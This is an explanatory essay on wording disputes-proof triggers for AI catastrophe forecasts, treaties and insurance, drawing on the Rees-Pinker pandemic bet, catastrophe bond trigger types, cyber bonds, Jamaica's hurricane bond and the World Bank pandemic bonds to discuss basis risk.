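# Writing resolution triggers for AI catastrophe that neither side can dispute

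## A bet on catastrophe and what its wording left out

A resolution trigger is a written condition that settles a forecast, activates a treaty duty or releases money. Insurers use triggers to decide when a bond pays out after a hurricane, and forecasters use them to score predictions. A treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would need one to specify when its parties must act. The wording matters most where the parties already disagree about the risk, because each side tends to interpret an unclear condition according to what it already believes. People disagree widely about the risk of AI catastrophe, and there is little experience in writing triggers for it. However, a wager about biotechnology has already been drafted, applied to a real disaster and settled.

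In 2017 the Harvard cognitive scientist Steven Pinker bet against a prediction that Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, had posted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers. Rees predicted that one event of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in the space of six months, and that those six months would begin by the end of 2020. Rees recounted in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), an article they wrote together, that the stake was $400, the winnings would go to charity, and he fervently hoped to lose.

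The detailed terms addressed several points that the headline sentence left open. The count would come from the World Health Organization (WHO), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a British body abbreviated as BPHS. If their figures differed, the highest would stand. Casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, and would exclude deaths that the pathogen caused only indirectly. Rees defined "bioerror" as "something which has the same effect as a terror attack" but which comes from inadvertence instead of evil intent. Under the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*, the bet is settled if the two bettors agree on who won. Otherwise the foundation, which runs the site, adjudicates and must name a winner, since the rules allow no partial wins.

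COVID-19 easily met the bet's threshold. WHO's *The true death toll of COVID-19* (2021) gives 1,813,188 reported deaths by 31 December 2020. In *Wuhan wager*, an account of the bet up to December 2024, the science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, puts at least half a million of the confirmed deaths before the end of June. That leaves about 1.3 million for the second half of the year, which is over the threshold even without counting hospital patients. WHO also estimated at least 3 million excess deaths for 2020, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. That estimate includes indirect deaths, which the bet's terms excluded. In a pandemic half as deadly, the choice between reported and excess deaths could have decided the bet.

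The time window also had a small flaw. Read literally, the wording allowed a six-month period that started on 31 December 2020 and ran until the end of June 2021. But Rees and Pinker treated the bet as due in the first week of January, and the website UnHerd gave its time frame as 2017 to 2020. Nobody needed to argue about the deadline, since COVID-19 had passed one million well before the end of 2020.

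Rees had phrased the bet to exclude natural pandemics, and Pinker would not have accepted it otherwise, so the outcome depended on where the virus came from. The terms named three bodies to count the casualties but none to determine the origin, and they set no standard of proof. When the two men conferred in January 2021, most experts held that the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. They agreed at once to wait, because they could not dismiss a leak of an altered coronavirus from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. By June of that year, they thought they might never be able to settle the bet.

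Five more years have not settled where the pandemic came from. WHO (2025) reported that a panel of 27 experts had concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested spillover from animals, but China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences or the details that WHO wanted about Wuhan's animal markets and laboratories. WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses had to remain under consideration. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes a July 2026 Senate hearing that reopened the dispute, with the Trump administration still maintaining that the virus leaked from a laboratory and most virologists who study pandemic origins still maintaining that it came from animals.

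### How the two men settled

In *Betting men*, a letter to the magazine that had run Ridley's article, Pinker (2024) called the original bet "too-vague-to-settle". He explained that he and Rees had adopted a question on Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for future events, because it had a criterion and a deadline. Ridley dates the agreement to 2022. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. The Metaculus question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), closed on 1 January 2025 and resolved No, so Pinker won under the agreed rule.

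The new condition settled the bet because an agency's silence counted as No. In December 2024, Ridley went through the list and found no agency likely to take a position. The CDC and the European, Canadian, Korean, Japanese, Singaporean, Hong Kong and German agencies had not taken one. He expected nothing from the Chinese agency or WHO, and Public Health England no longer existed. Pinker therefore won even though the cause was unknown. If the two men had instead bet on whether two agencies would declare an *animal* origin more likely than not, the same silence would have sent the money to Rees's charity. Any condition of this form decides unknown cases in favor of one side, and the parties should check which side before they sign.

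Timing and the choice of source mattered as well. Klepper (2025), in *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*, reported that a US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) assessment favoured a laboratory origin, though with low confidence. The CIA released it on 25 January 2025, 24 days after the question closed. An earlier release would not have helped Rees either, because the CIA is not a public health agency.

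Other people wrote conditions on the same dispute and got different kinds of answer. Metaculus' *Will any body of the US federal government conclude that COVID-19 originated* (2021) resolved as Ambiguous. The word "conclude" leaves room to argue about how sure a body has to be, whereas "more likely than not" settles that point. Metaculus' *By 2025, will a majority of US Intelligence Community organizations support* (2021) resolved No. A much larger private wager relied on polls of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, instead of official bodies. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* (August 2026) disclosed that its writer had won $250,000 on whether two years of new evidence would swing those polls towards a laboratory leak. The polls barely moved. His bet relied at least as much on the general rule that decisive evidence rarely turns up four to six years after an event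 as on the merits of the case.

### The parts of a trigger

The 2017 terms and their replacement, taken together, bring out nine parts that a trigger needs. The bet had most of them.

| Part | What it fixes | Terms of 2017 | Terms adopted later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The kind of occurrence that counts | A "single event" of bioterror or bioerror, with no rule for telling one event from several | Public statements by health agencies |
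| Quantity | The thing to measure | Casualties, ideally including hospital patients | Number of agencies |
| Threshold | The number that the quantity must reach | One million | Two, from a list of 11 |
| Time window | The period in which it must happen | Six months, starting by 31 December 2020 | Before 1 January 2025 |
| Cause | What must have brought the event about | Terror or error, with no test and no standard of proof | A laboratory origin, "more likely than not" |
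| Source | Whose published finding the parties will use | Three health bodies for the count; **missing** for the cause | The listed agencies |
| Decider | Who rules on a case that the wording does not settle | The Long Now Foundation, if the bettors disagree | Both men accept the Metaculus result |
| Fallback | What happens if the source stops, changes or gives no answer | The highest count stands if the figures differ; **missing** for an unknown cause | Silence means No |
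| Consequence | What follows once the condition holds | $400 to the winner's charity | The same |

Both gaps marked in the table concern the cause. A later question on nearly the same subject shows one way to fill the first. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* requires at least two declarations from listed sources before an event counts as caused by human activity. It covers both accidental and intentional release but excludes any organism that already exists in its current form outside a laboratory, so a wild virus that escaped unaltered from a freezer would not count. As COVID-19 unfolded, Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win if the virus came from a laboratory, and Pinker mentions no exception for an unaltered virus in his letter. Either rule is defensible, but they had chosen neither in 2017, and Rees's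 definition of bioerror, which is based on effect and intent, leaves unclear which was meant.

Bettors can easily forget to name a fallback because a source that exists today seems permanent. In 2022, two bettors adopted a list that included Public Health England, which by Ridley's account was gone before the deadline. Bets on AI carry the same risk when they rely on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare systems. On the prediction market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, hosted by Manifold, one of the bettors expected to lose unless "something weird" happened, such as people ceasing to publish results on every benchmark in the bet. Without a fallback, the losing side would have avoided defeat by accident.

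### What "beyond dispute" can mean

No wording stops a determined loser from complaining. A more useful standard is whether the parties can accept the result while still disagreeing about the risk, and a trigger meets it when it passes four tests:

1. The parties can find the answer in time.
2. The source is outside both parties' control.
3. The wording covers the foreseeable cases.
4. A procedure that the parties agreed beforehand covers the rest.

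"In time" means before the consequence falls due. The casualty count was available in time because WHO published reported deaths as the pandemic went on, but the origin was not established in time. A trigger that depends on the true cause of a disaster may never resolve. Using somebody's published judgement of the cause by a set date avoids this problem, but that judgement may be wrong or may never come.

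Neither Rees nor Pinker had any influence over WHO or the CDC, so the source was independent of both of them. A treaty with the same wording would fail that test if China were a party, because China held much of the evidence about Wuhan and did not hand it over. A source can also become less independent if its members know how much money depends on their answer. The winner of the $250,000 wager kept its terms secret for two years to avoid biasing the resolution.

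Pinker writes in his letter that neither man expected events to be so "causally ambiguous", so neither saw a need for rigorous criteria. But the case was foreseeable. In their joint article, they mention Britain's 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak, which began with a leak from the Pirbright laboratory. Anyone drafting in 2017 could have asked what would happen if a virus appeared near a laboratory and nobody could prove where it came from. Near misses, where an outcome fits the purpose of the wording but not its letter, are also foreseeable. Traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* worried about this in a bet between two men they called Eliezer and Paul. One trader feared that a bettor would concede he had lost by the letter but say his prediction was right in spirit.

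The bet did better on the fourth test than its reputation suggests. It had a procedure from the start, and the Long Now Foundation could have picked a winner, although its published rules do not say how to do so when the facts are unknown. Rees and Pinker never needed the procedure because, years after the disaster began, they agreed to use the criterion that Metaculus had written. That worked because they respected each other and had $400 at stake. By 2022, parties with a billion dollars or a national industry at stake would each have been calculating which new criterion would favour them, so the procedure has to exist before the event.

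Passing all four tests settles whether a trigger was met, but people can still argue that it was the wrong trigger. Ridley never claimed that two agencies had made the required statements. He accepted that Pinker would win under the 2022 terms, but thought the wrong man would be winning because, in his view, COVID-19 was exactly what Rees had predicted. Pinker partly agreed. He told Ridley that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, and he wrote in his letter that winning the bet did not resolve the scientific question. Disputes over whether the condition was met should go to the source and then to the decider, but objections that it measured the wrong thing should be raised during drafting, because a decider who considers them after the event is rewriting the contract.

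### Who needs such triggers for AI

The parties who would use a trigger for AI catastrophe include forecasters and the funders who rely on them, governments negotiating limits on dangerous systems, AI developers that promise to stop under stated conditions, and insurers. They disagree partly because they hold different beliefs about the danger, and time has not narrowed those differences much. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts to debate threats to humanity, including AI. It aimed partly to find out whether accuracy on short-run questions goes with particular views on long-run danger, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found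 that the two groups did about equally well overall, so neither can cite a better record to persuade the other. The parties also have conflicting interests. A developer that must halt work or pay damages has reason to read a condition narrowly, while a person seeking compensation has reason to read it broadly. Developers also tend to hold the evidence. When Astral Codex Ten listed recent AI hacking incidents in August 2026, the information came from OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot, whose own systems were involved.

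## Four ways to trigger a catastrophe bond

AI developers hold most of the evidence about their own systems, just as an insurer knows more about its losses than anyone who agrees to cover them. The catastrophe bond market has worked with that imbalance for about thirty years. Investors in a catastrophe bond lose some or all of the money they put in if a defined disaster occurs. *Catastrophe Bonds* (Braun and Kousky, 2021) traces the idea to Hurricane Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992 and left insurers short of reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy. The first bonds followed in the mid-1990s. In late November 2026 Artemis, a trade publication that tracks the market, put the amount outstanding at $67.6 billion.

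### How the bond works

The sponsor is the party that wants protection, usually an insurer or reinsurer but sometimes a company or a state. It sets up a special purpose vehicle, a company with no employees and no other business. The vehicle signs a reinsurance contract with the sponsor and sells bonds to investors. It then invests their principal in safe assets such as US Treasury bills, which it holds in a trust account as collateral. Investors receive a coupon, which combines the interest on the collateral with a premium from the sponsor. When the insurer AXIS sold a two-year bond against cyber disasters in 2023, the premium was 9.75% a year on top of the return on a Treasury money market fund (Insurance Journal, 2023). If a disaster meets the trigger during the bond's term, typically about three years, some or all of the principal goes to the sponsor. Otherwise investors get it back when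 the bond expires.

Investors' money sits in trust from the start, so an investor's refusal to pay or bankruptcy can't block a payout. This protection depends on the collateral, which investment banks often guaranteed until 2008. Lehman Brothers was guaranteeing the collateral for four bonds when it collapsed that year, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Insurance-Linked Securities and Catastrophe Bonds* (2022). Sponsors have since moved to simpler assets. A party that wants to avoid a loss therefore has little to contest except the trigger. Artemis' *Catastrophe Bond Triggers* says a trigger must rest on objective, auditable data and leave no dispute over whether an event met it. The four types in use only partly meet that standard.

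### What each trigger measures

An indemnity trigger depends on the sponsor's losses. The sponsor settles its customers' claims, and the bond starts to pay once the total passes an agreed figure. The payout closely tracks the harm, but investors have to rely on the sponsor's numbers. A sponsor with a bond in place might write riskier policies or settle claims too generously. Investors can also question whether a claim resulted from the disaster. Checking takes time, so an indemnity bond may take two to three years to pay, compared with three months for the other types, according to the OECD's *Catastrophe bonds in Asia and the Pacific*.

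Some evidence supports investors' worries. The OECD cites a 2020 study by Götze and Gürtler, who found that insurers with indemnity bonds took less care before a disaster but did not seem to behave worse once a disaster had put the bond at risk. They also found that sponsors try harder to contain losses when they keep a share of them. To limit the delay, indemnity bonds typically include a commutation clause, which gives investors a definite end date by forcing a final settlement even if some claims are still open. The American Academy of Actuaries points out that the sponsor may then be unable to recover losses that emerge later.

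An industry-loss trigger replaces the sponsor's figure with an estimate of what the disaster cost all insurers together. In the United States, the usual source is Property Claim Services (PCS), which collects loss reports from insurers and adds them up. For example, a bond might pay once the total reaches $25 billion. The sponsor has almost no influence over that total and does not have to disclose its own portfolio. *Constructs in Industry Loss Cat Bonds* (2024), by the law firm Walkers, suggests that this neutrality can also make payment faster. But the first estimate appears soon after the disaster and changes as claims come in, so the contract has to specify which estimate counts. The sponsor also takes on basis risk, since its own losses may be heavy in a disaster that costs the industry too little to trigger payment.

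Parametric triggers use a physical measurement instead of a sum of money. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the subway, had trouble finding insurance. In 2013 it sponsored a $200 million bond triggered by the water level at selected tidal gauges. Braun and Kousky explain that readings at these gauges correlated highly with subway flooding. The parties can settle such a bond within days, because the readings are available at once and neither side can influence a storm surge. They can still dispute the instruments, and if a gauge fails during the storm, they have no reading to use unless the contract names a fallback.

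A parametric trigger also preserves the sponsor's incentive to prevent damage. If the transport authority waterproofs its tunnels, it receives the same payout for the same water level and keeps the savings. A 2000 study by Doherty and Mahul, cited by the OECD, found that parametric instruments preserve this incentive, unlike indemnity instruments. However, parametric triggers have the most basis risk of the four types.

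The fourth type, the modelled-loss trigger, relies on a computer simulation. The sponsor prepares a database of the property it covers. After a disaster, the event's physical measurements go into agreed software, which estimates the damage. This avoids the wait for claims, but the estimate can differ from the real loss. Investors also need to understand the model and its data to know what they are buying. Modelled-loss triggers were more common in the market's early years and had almost disappeared by 2021, according to Braun and Kousky.

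Sponsors can also combine trigger types, either by using a different one for each kind of disaster or by applying two in sequence to the same disaster. The OECD warns that investors may find these combinations too complex to understand.

### From a reported loss to a payout

Once a figure exists, the calculation agent, a party that the contract appoints, turns it into a payment. Under the proportional rule, the bond begins to pay at the attachment point and pays its full limit at the exhaustion point:

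payout = limit × (reported loss − attachment point) ÷ (exhaustion point − attachment point)

The result cannot go below zero or above the limit. For example, an industry-loss bond might have a limit of $200 million, an attachment point of $10 billion and an exhaustion point of $15 billion. A reported loss of $12 billion is two-fifths of the way from the attachment point to the exhaustion point, so the sponsor receives $80 million. If a revision raises the loss to $13.7 billion, the payout becomes $148 million.

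An all-or-nothing trigger pays the whole limit as soon as the loss reaches a single threshold. The table compares the bond above with an all-or-nothing bond of the same size that has a $13 billion threshold.

| Reported loss | Proportional payout | All-or-nothing payout |
|---|---|---|
| $12.0 billion | $80 million | $0 |
| $12.9 billion | $116 million | $0 |
| $13.1 billion | $124 million | $200 million |
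| $13.7 billion | $148 million | $200 million |

A revision from $12.9 billion to $13.1 billion, less than 2%, adds $8 million to the first bond's payout and $200 million to the second's. Either party to the second bond could reasonably spend millions on lawyers to contest it. The proportional rule gives the parties more occasions to argue, because every revision between $10 billion and $15 billion changes the payment. But each $100 million revision changes it by only $4 million, which may not be worth a lawsuit.

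Drafters can also have a bond pay out in steps. Braun and Kousky describe a parametric bond that pays half its principal for a Category 3 storm in a certain location and all of it for Category 4 or higher. Each step puts only half the principal at stake, but the parties now have two thresholds to dispute. A forecast question that resolves Yes or No is like an all-or-nothing bond, because a small difference near the threshold can change the whole result. The same was true of the bet between Rees and Pinker.

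### Why the slowest type dominates

Indemnity bonds rely on one party's figures and take the longest to pay, but they make up most of the market. They accounted for almost 78% of the amount issued in 2026 up to early September, the highest share of any year, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market shifts further towards indemnity triggers and per-occurrence coverage* (2026). In 2022 the share was 67.5%. For the second quarter of 2026, Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) gives 81% for indemnity, 15% for industry-loss and just over 3% for parametric triggers. (ILS stands for insurance-linked securities, which include catastrophe bonds.) In the third quarter of 2025, however, industry-loss triggers had the largest share, as Reinsurance News reported.

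The main reason is that most sponsors are insurers, and an insurer wants cover that rises with the claims it owes. Accounting rules also favor indemnity bonds. A sponsor can book an indemnity bond as reinsurance but must treat an industry-loss bond as a derivative. Regulators also allow a full reduction in the capital an insurer must hold when it uses an indemnity bond, because the bond leaves no gap between loss and cover. Much of the recent rise is due to newcomers. Artemis counted 14 first-time sponsors in 2026 by early September. Many recent newcomers have been primary insurers, which sell policies directly to the public and want bonds that work like the rest of their reinsurance.

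Reinsurers accept industry-loss triggers more readily because their portfolios are broad enough that their losses tend to move with the industry's. Governments usually choose parametric triggers because they need cash immediately after a disaster and because much of their cost, such as police overtime and lost tax revenue, never appears in an insurance claim. Parametric bonds issued in the second quarter of 2026 totaled $360 million, exactly the combined size of that quarter's bonds for Jamaica, Tajikistan and the Kyrgyz Republic.

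Investors also had to accept indemnity triggers. In the early 2000s, many favored parametric and industry-loss triggers because understanding these took little knowledge of insurance. They have since become familiar with insurers' data and with the models that estimate disaster losses. How much extra they still charge for indemnity triggers is less clear. The OECD cites one study that found higher premiums on indemnity bonds and another, covering 2002 to 2012, that found no significant effect of trigger type. A market report covered by Insurance Journal (2018) found that the discount for index triggers, which do not use the sponsor's own losses, had typically shrunk as data improved, but that it often rises considerably where the data are poor or the risk is exceptionally hard to model. Both conditions hold for AI catastrophe, so the success of indemnity triggers for hurricanes is weak evidence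 that they would suit AI.

### Cyber catastrophe bonds

The closest existing instrument to an AI catastrophe bond is the cyber catastrophe bond, which protects insurers against a very large cyberattack or computer failure. Sponsors have tried all four trigger types in this small market. Most publicly marketed cyber bonds use indemnity triggers, but the reinsurer Swiss Re sponsored one in 2023 with an industry-loss trigger. Its attachment point is $9 billion and its exhaustion point is $11.5 billion, according to Artemis. Under the proportional rule, a $10 billion cyber disaster would cost its investors 40% of their principal. Another reinsurer, Hannover Re, has a parametric bond, Cumulus Re, that covers cloud outages.

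The British insurer Beazley is the most active sponsor. Beazley said it had $670 million of cyber bonds after its fourth large deal, in December 2025, Reinsurance News reported. That deal used an indemnity trigger and raised $300 million in three classes of notes. The terms below are from Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)*. The spread is the yearly premium that investors receive on top of the return on the collateral.

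| Class | Size | Beazley losses covered, in part | Chance of reaching that level | Expected loss | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $140 million | $1 billion to $1.4 billion | 0.98% | 0.82% | 7% |
| B | $100 million | $600 million to $1 billion | 1.81% | 1.31% | 9% |
| C | $60 million | $500 million to $600 million | 2.33% | 2.05% | 10.5% |

The probabilities are modelled estimates from the start of marketing. The spreads are between 5 and 8.5 times the expected loss, compared with an average of 2.29 times for all catastrophe bonds in the second quarter of 2026. Part of the difference is because bonds with a very low expected loss often pay a high multiple whatever they cover. Artemis reported that brokers at Gallagher Re, whose sister firm structured Beazley's deal, said at the January 2026 renewals that the "innovation premium" on cyber bonds had disappeared. But judging by these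 spreads, investors were still asking for substantial compensation.

The wording of the contracts partly explains their caution. Beazley's bond pays per occurrence, so a single event has to cause enough loss to reach the attachment point. The alternative is an annual aggregate bond, which adds up losses from the year's events. An insurer can usually tell which claims belong to a hurricane because it has a name and a track. A cyber event has neither, so the contract has to define which losses belong to it. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, found that cyber bonds differ in the perils they include, their time limits, the damages they cover and the wording of their exclusions. An investor who holds two cannot assume that the same attack would count under both. Artemis' *Cyber cat bonds draw interest, but caution prevails* describes a Swiss investment manager, Solidum Partners,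 that had stayed out of the market. It noted that many investors like transparent parametric triggers, but that cyber bonds with parametric or modelled-loss triggers remained niche.

The risk itself appeared to change in April 2026. *Claude Mythos, silent AI and the insurance industry's next inflection point* (Healy, McCoy and Hopkins, 2026) describes how finance ministers, central bankers and regulators held urgent discussions in Washington that month about Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased AI system from Anthropic. Mythos is very good at finding flaws in software, and insurers feared that criminals with similar tools could exploit them fast enough to cause mass claims. S&P Global reported that the industry was on guard but had not yet seen much of this.

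In July 2026, Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news* reported the investment manager Man Group's view that per-occurrence terms and high attachment points should provide meaningful insulation for existing bonds. This is convincing if AI mainly produces more attacks of ordinary size, because a thousand separate break-ins do not add up to one event. It is less convincing if AI lets an attacker use one flaw against thousands of companies at once, because the losses could then count as a single occurrence and investors would have to pay under the same terms.

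New deals could have tested that verdict, but sponsors offered none for months. As of September 2026, the year's only cyber bond was a renewal of Cumulus Re, and there had been no deals under Rule 144A, the US rule that allows large institutions to trade privately placed securities. Brittany Baker of CyberCube, which models cyber risk, attributed the gap to cheap traditional reinsurance. She said in Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026) that investor demand exceeded the supply of bonds. *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (Evans, 2026) reported that Beazley returned to the market on 23 November, seeking at least $200 million. Investors bought the previous series before Mythos appeared, so the new spreads will be a better guide to their view of AI than their comments are, although falling reinsurance prices will make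 the two series harder to compare.

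## Basis risk, the gap between trigger and harm

Investors in a parametric cyber bond such as Cumulus Re can check the measurement that determines whether they lose their money. The sponsor worries that a ruinous attack might leave that measurement below the threshold, so the bond would not pay. Basis risk covers both this case and the opposite one, in which the bond pays for an event that did little damage. Two error rates describe it. The miss rate is the chance that the trigger fails to fire when a catastrophe happens, and the false-firing rate is the chance that it fires when none has happened.

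Suppose that a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. The trigger catches 80% of catastrophes, and in a year without one it has a 1% chance of firing anyway. Over 10,000 such years there would be about 200 catastrophes, of which the trigger would catch 160 and miss 40. In the other 9,800 years it would fire falsely 98 times. Only 160 of the 258 firings, or 62%, would be real. In general, if p is the yearly chance of catastrophe, c the share caught and f the false-firing rate:

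share of firings that are real = p × c ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

The false firings add up because quiet years outnumber catastrophes by 49 to 1. The result also depends heavily on p, the yearly chance of catastrophe, which people disagree about for AI. A sceptic who puts p at 0.1% would expect 8 real firings and about 100 false ones in 10,000 years, so only 7% of firings would be real. Two parties can therefore agree on both error rates, see the same trigger fire and reasonably draw opposite conclusions, at least where the harm is hard to observe. To raise the sceptic's figure to 62%, the drafters would have to cut the false-firing rate from 1% to about 0.05%.

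Moving the threshold to lower the rate of misses usually raises the rate of false firings, and vice versa. Sponsors mostly fear misses, while investors and forecasters fear false firings, which distort forecasters' scores.

### One bond and two hurricanes

Two hurricanes hit Jamaica within 16 months, and its catastrophe bond paid out for only one. The World Bank issued the $150 million bond in 2024 to cover four hurricane seasons. Its trigger uses a storm's path and its central pressure in millibars (mb), which is lower in stronger storms. Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe* describes a grid of 19 boxes on and around the island, each with its own pressure threshold. The bond pays only if the storm passes through a box while its pressure is at or below that box's threshold. Payouts rise linearly from 30% of the principal, or $45 million, to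 100%. Artemis put the initial yearly chance of a payout at 2.34%, or about once in 43 years.

Hurricane Beryl passed Jamaica on 3 July 2024. In *Tropical Cyclone Report*, the US National Hurricane Center's official account, Beven, Fritz and Alaka (2025) put its centre 15 to 20 nautical miles off the south coast and estimated its pressure at 959 mb early that afternoon and 960 mb six hours later. According to Artemis, the two boxes that Beryl crossed had thresholds of 950 mb and 940 mb. The next closest box had a threshold of 960 mb, so a storm of the same strength on a slightly different track could have triggered the bond. In Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024), Robert Muir-Wood of Moody's said that the pressure was one or two millibars too high in one or two zones. This conflicts with Artemis' figures, which are more specific but came from market sources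 before any official determination.

Beryl killed four people in Jamaica and cost the country an estimated $995 million. The Vulnerable Twenty Group, which represents countries highly exposed to climate change, argued that the bond's rigid conditions protected investors and left Jamaica at risk. Michael Bennett of the World Bank replied that catastrophe bonds are for rare disasters and said, "The parameter isn’t the fine print, it is the print." His colleague George Richardson added that more frequent payouts would mean higher premiums.

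Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with an estimated pressure of 892 mb (National Hurricane Center, *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update*, 2025). It killed 45 people there and caused an estimated $8.8 billion in losses (The Watchers, *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane*, 2026). This time the bond paid in full. The calculation agent, AIR Worldwide, confirmed the result nine days after landfall, and the World Bank (2025) announced it on 7 November. Months later, the official landfall pressure was revised to 897 mb, according to The Weather Network's *305 km/h*. That 5 mb revision is larger than the margin by which Beryl missed the trigger in Muir-Wood's account.

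Whether Beryl counts as a miss depends on what harm the bond was meant to cover. Officials had declared the whole island a disaster area, and by that standard the trigger failed. If the bond was meant for a loss that Jamaica should expect once in 43 years, the result is easier to defend, since Melissa did almost nine times as much damage as Beryl. If the parameter defines the catastrophe, as in Bennett's reply, the trigger can never miss. Nobody can estimate a miss rate until the parties have defined a catastrophe separately from the trigger.

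Jamaica renewed its cover in May 2026 with a $200 million bond. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) gives a 3.86% yearly chance of a payout and a premium of 6.75% a year. In 2024 the sellers had offered investors between 6.25% and 7%, so for a similar premium Jamaica got a bond about 65% more likely to pay out than the 2024 one. Market prices can change between issues, so this doesn't refute Richardson. Part of the increase in the chance of a payout may also come from a new model rather than a looser trigger, because a different firm modelled the risk in 2026 and Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2026* describes a grid similar to the old one.

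### The pandemic bonds

Jamaica's trigger uses two measurements. The World Bank tried something much more complicated in 2017, when it arranged $320 million of bonds and $105 million of swaps, contracts with insurers that worked in the same way. The money was for the world's poorest countries in an epidemic, and donors paid the premiums. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus, all of which had to hold:

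- a rolling total of at least 250 cases
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible for the Bank's lending
- at least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak
- laboratory or other confirmation of more than 20% of cases
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- exponential growth of cases in the eligible countries, as calculated by AIR Worldwide

Ebola had separate terms, and an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo tested them first. Artemis reported that by December 2018, confirmed deaths had passed the level for a 30% payout on the $95 million class of notes that covered Ebola. But the notes also required the disease to spread across borders. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020) explains that at least 20 people had to die in each of two countries, so investors asked whether bodies carried over the border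 would count. The bonds paid nothing for this outbreak, and Bennett told the journalist Karin Strohecker that they were structured for cross-border events. A separate cash fund in the same programme, under a steering body, gave $50 million for the outbreak in 2019.

COVID-19 met the growth condition late. On 9 April 2020, the World Bank announced that AIR Worldwide had found no exponential growth in the eligible countries. More than 100,000 people had died worldwide by then, according to Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's pandemic*. On 16 April, AIR reported that the outbreak now met the condition. The payout was $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus. It consisted of all $150 million of the class that covered Ebola and a sixth of the $275 million class that mainly covered influenza. Bond investors lost $132.5 million, according to ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance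 for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million*, and the swaps supplied the rest. The Bank finished transferring the money to 64 countries by 30 September.

GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bonds' failings don't invalidate ILS yet* sorts criticism of the bonds into three kinds: the terms were too onerous and favored bondholders, investors should not profit from this type of disaster response, and such securities are unsuited to the task. Only the first is about the wording. Conor Meenan's *The future of pandemic financing* develops it, attributing the bonds' slowness and complexity at least partly to the growth condition. The condition required acceleration over 12 weeks, and by the time it was met, 59 of the poorest countries had already reported cases. A two-week calculation period and the payment schedule added to the delay. Meenan also says the bonds might easily not have paid at all if the reported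 cases had followed a slightly different path.

In the Bank's defence, it had chosen the conditions with WHO, using historical data, and had designed the bonds for the worst cases while the cash fund covered others. It also pointed out that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases when the trigger was met, 0.62% of the world total, and that donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums for a $195.84 million payout. The comparison with premiums is weak evidence of good design, since a bond with a badly worded trigger can still pay out more than it cost. The case count is better evidence that the money was early, but reported cases depend on testing, and the count had risen to 35,195 by 24 April, when the first $63 million arrived, according to Artemis. Meenan's last point is harder to answer, because the result had depended on a growth calculation that failed one week and passed the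 next. The Bank did not renew the bonds when they matured in July 2020.

### Why indisputable triggers tend to be less accurate

Both cases support a general argument that a trigger which is harder to dispute is usually less accurate. It has four premises:

1. Parties dispute a trigger when applying it takes judgement, or when one of them controls the information.
2. To avoid both problems, drafters choose a few quantities that an outsider can measure quickly, and a fixed rule for turning them into a result.
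3. The harm from a disaster also depends on many other things, and most of these are local, slow to emerge or hard to measure.
4. A trigger that leaves them out will sometimes disagree with the harm.

Hurricane Beryl illustrates the third premise. Three of the four people it killed in Jamaica died in freshwater floods, and central pressure does not measure rainfall. The American Academy of Actuaries finds the same pattern across the bond market, where the indemnity trigger tracks harm most closely but is the least transparent to investors.

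The second premise is weaker, because drafters can also prevent disputes by giving someone the final decision. AIR's findings on the pandemic bonds were final and binding on the Bank and the investors, even though the growth calculation was complicated. A contract can therefore use a complicated measure and still produce a result that neither party can overturn. The pandemic bonds gained little from using one, though, and the binding clause did not stop criticism from people outside the contract. Meenan accepts that complexity improves some parametric triggers, but warns that each extra part adds assumptions and another way to fail.

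The fourth premise does not specify how large the gap will be. The OECD cites a 1999 study by Harrington and Niehaus, who found that contracts based on an industry-loss index would have protected many US insurers effectively. In the same year, Major found substantial basis risk for Florida insurers that relied on a statewide index. An index can track a widely spread portfolio well but still fit a concentrated one badly. New York's tidal gauges performed well because they measured high water, which floods subways. The argument therefore describes a tendency, which drafters can weaken by measuring something close to the harm.

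### Three remedies

A graduated payout reduces the cost of a near miss. Jamaica's bond already had a sliding scale, but it started at 30%, so the first qualifying millibar was worth at least $45 million. If the payout in one box had instead risen evenly from zero at 960 mb to the full $150 million at 900 mb, each millibar would have been worth $2.5 million, and a miss by two would have cost Jamaica only $5 million. But a scale based on pressure still pays nothing for a weak storm that brings catastrophic rain.

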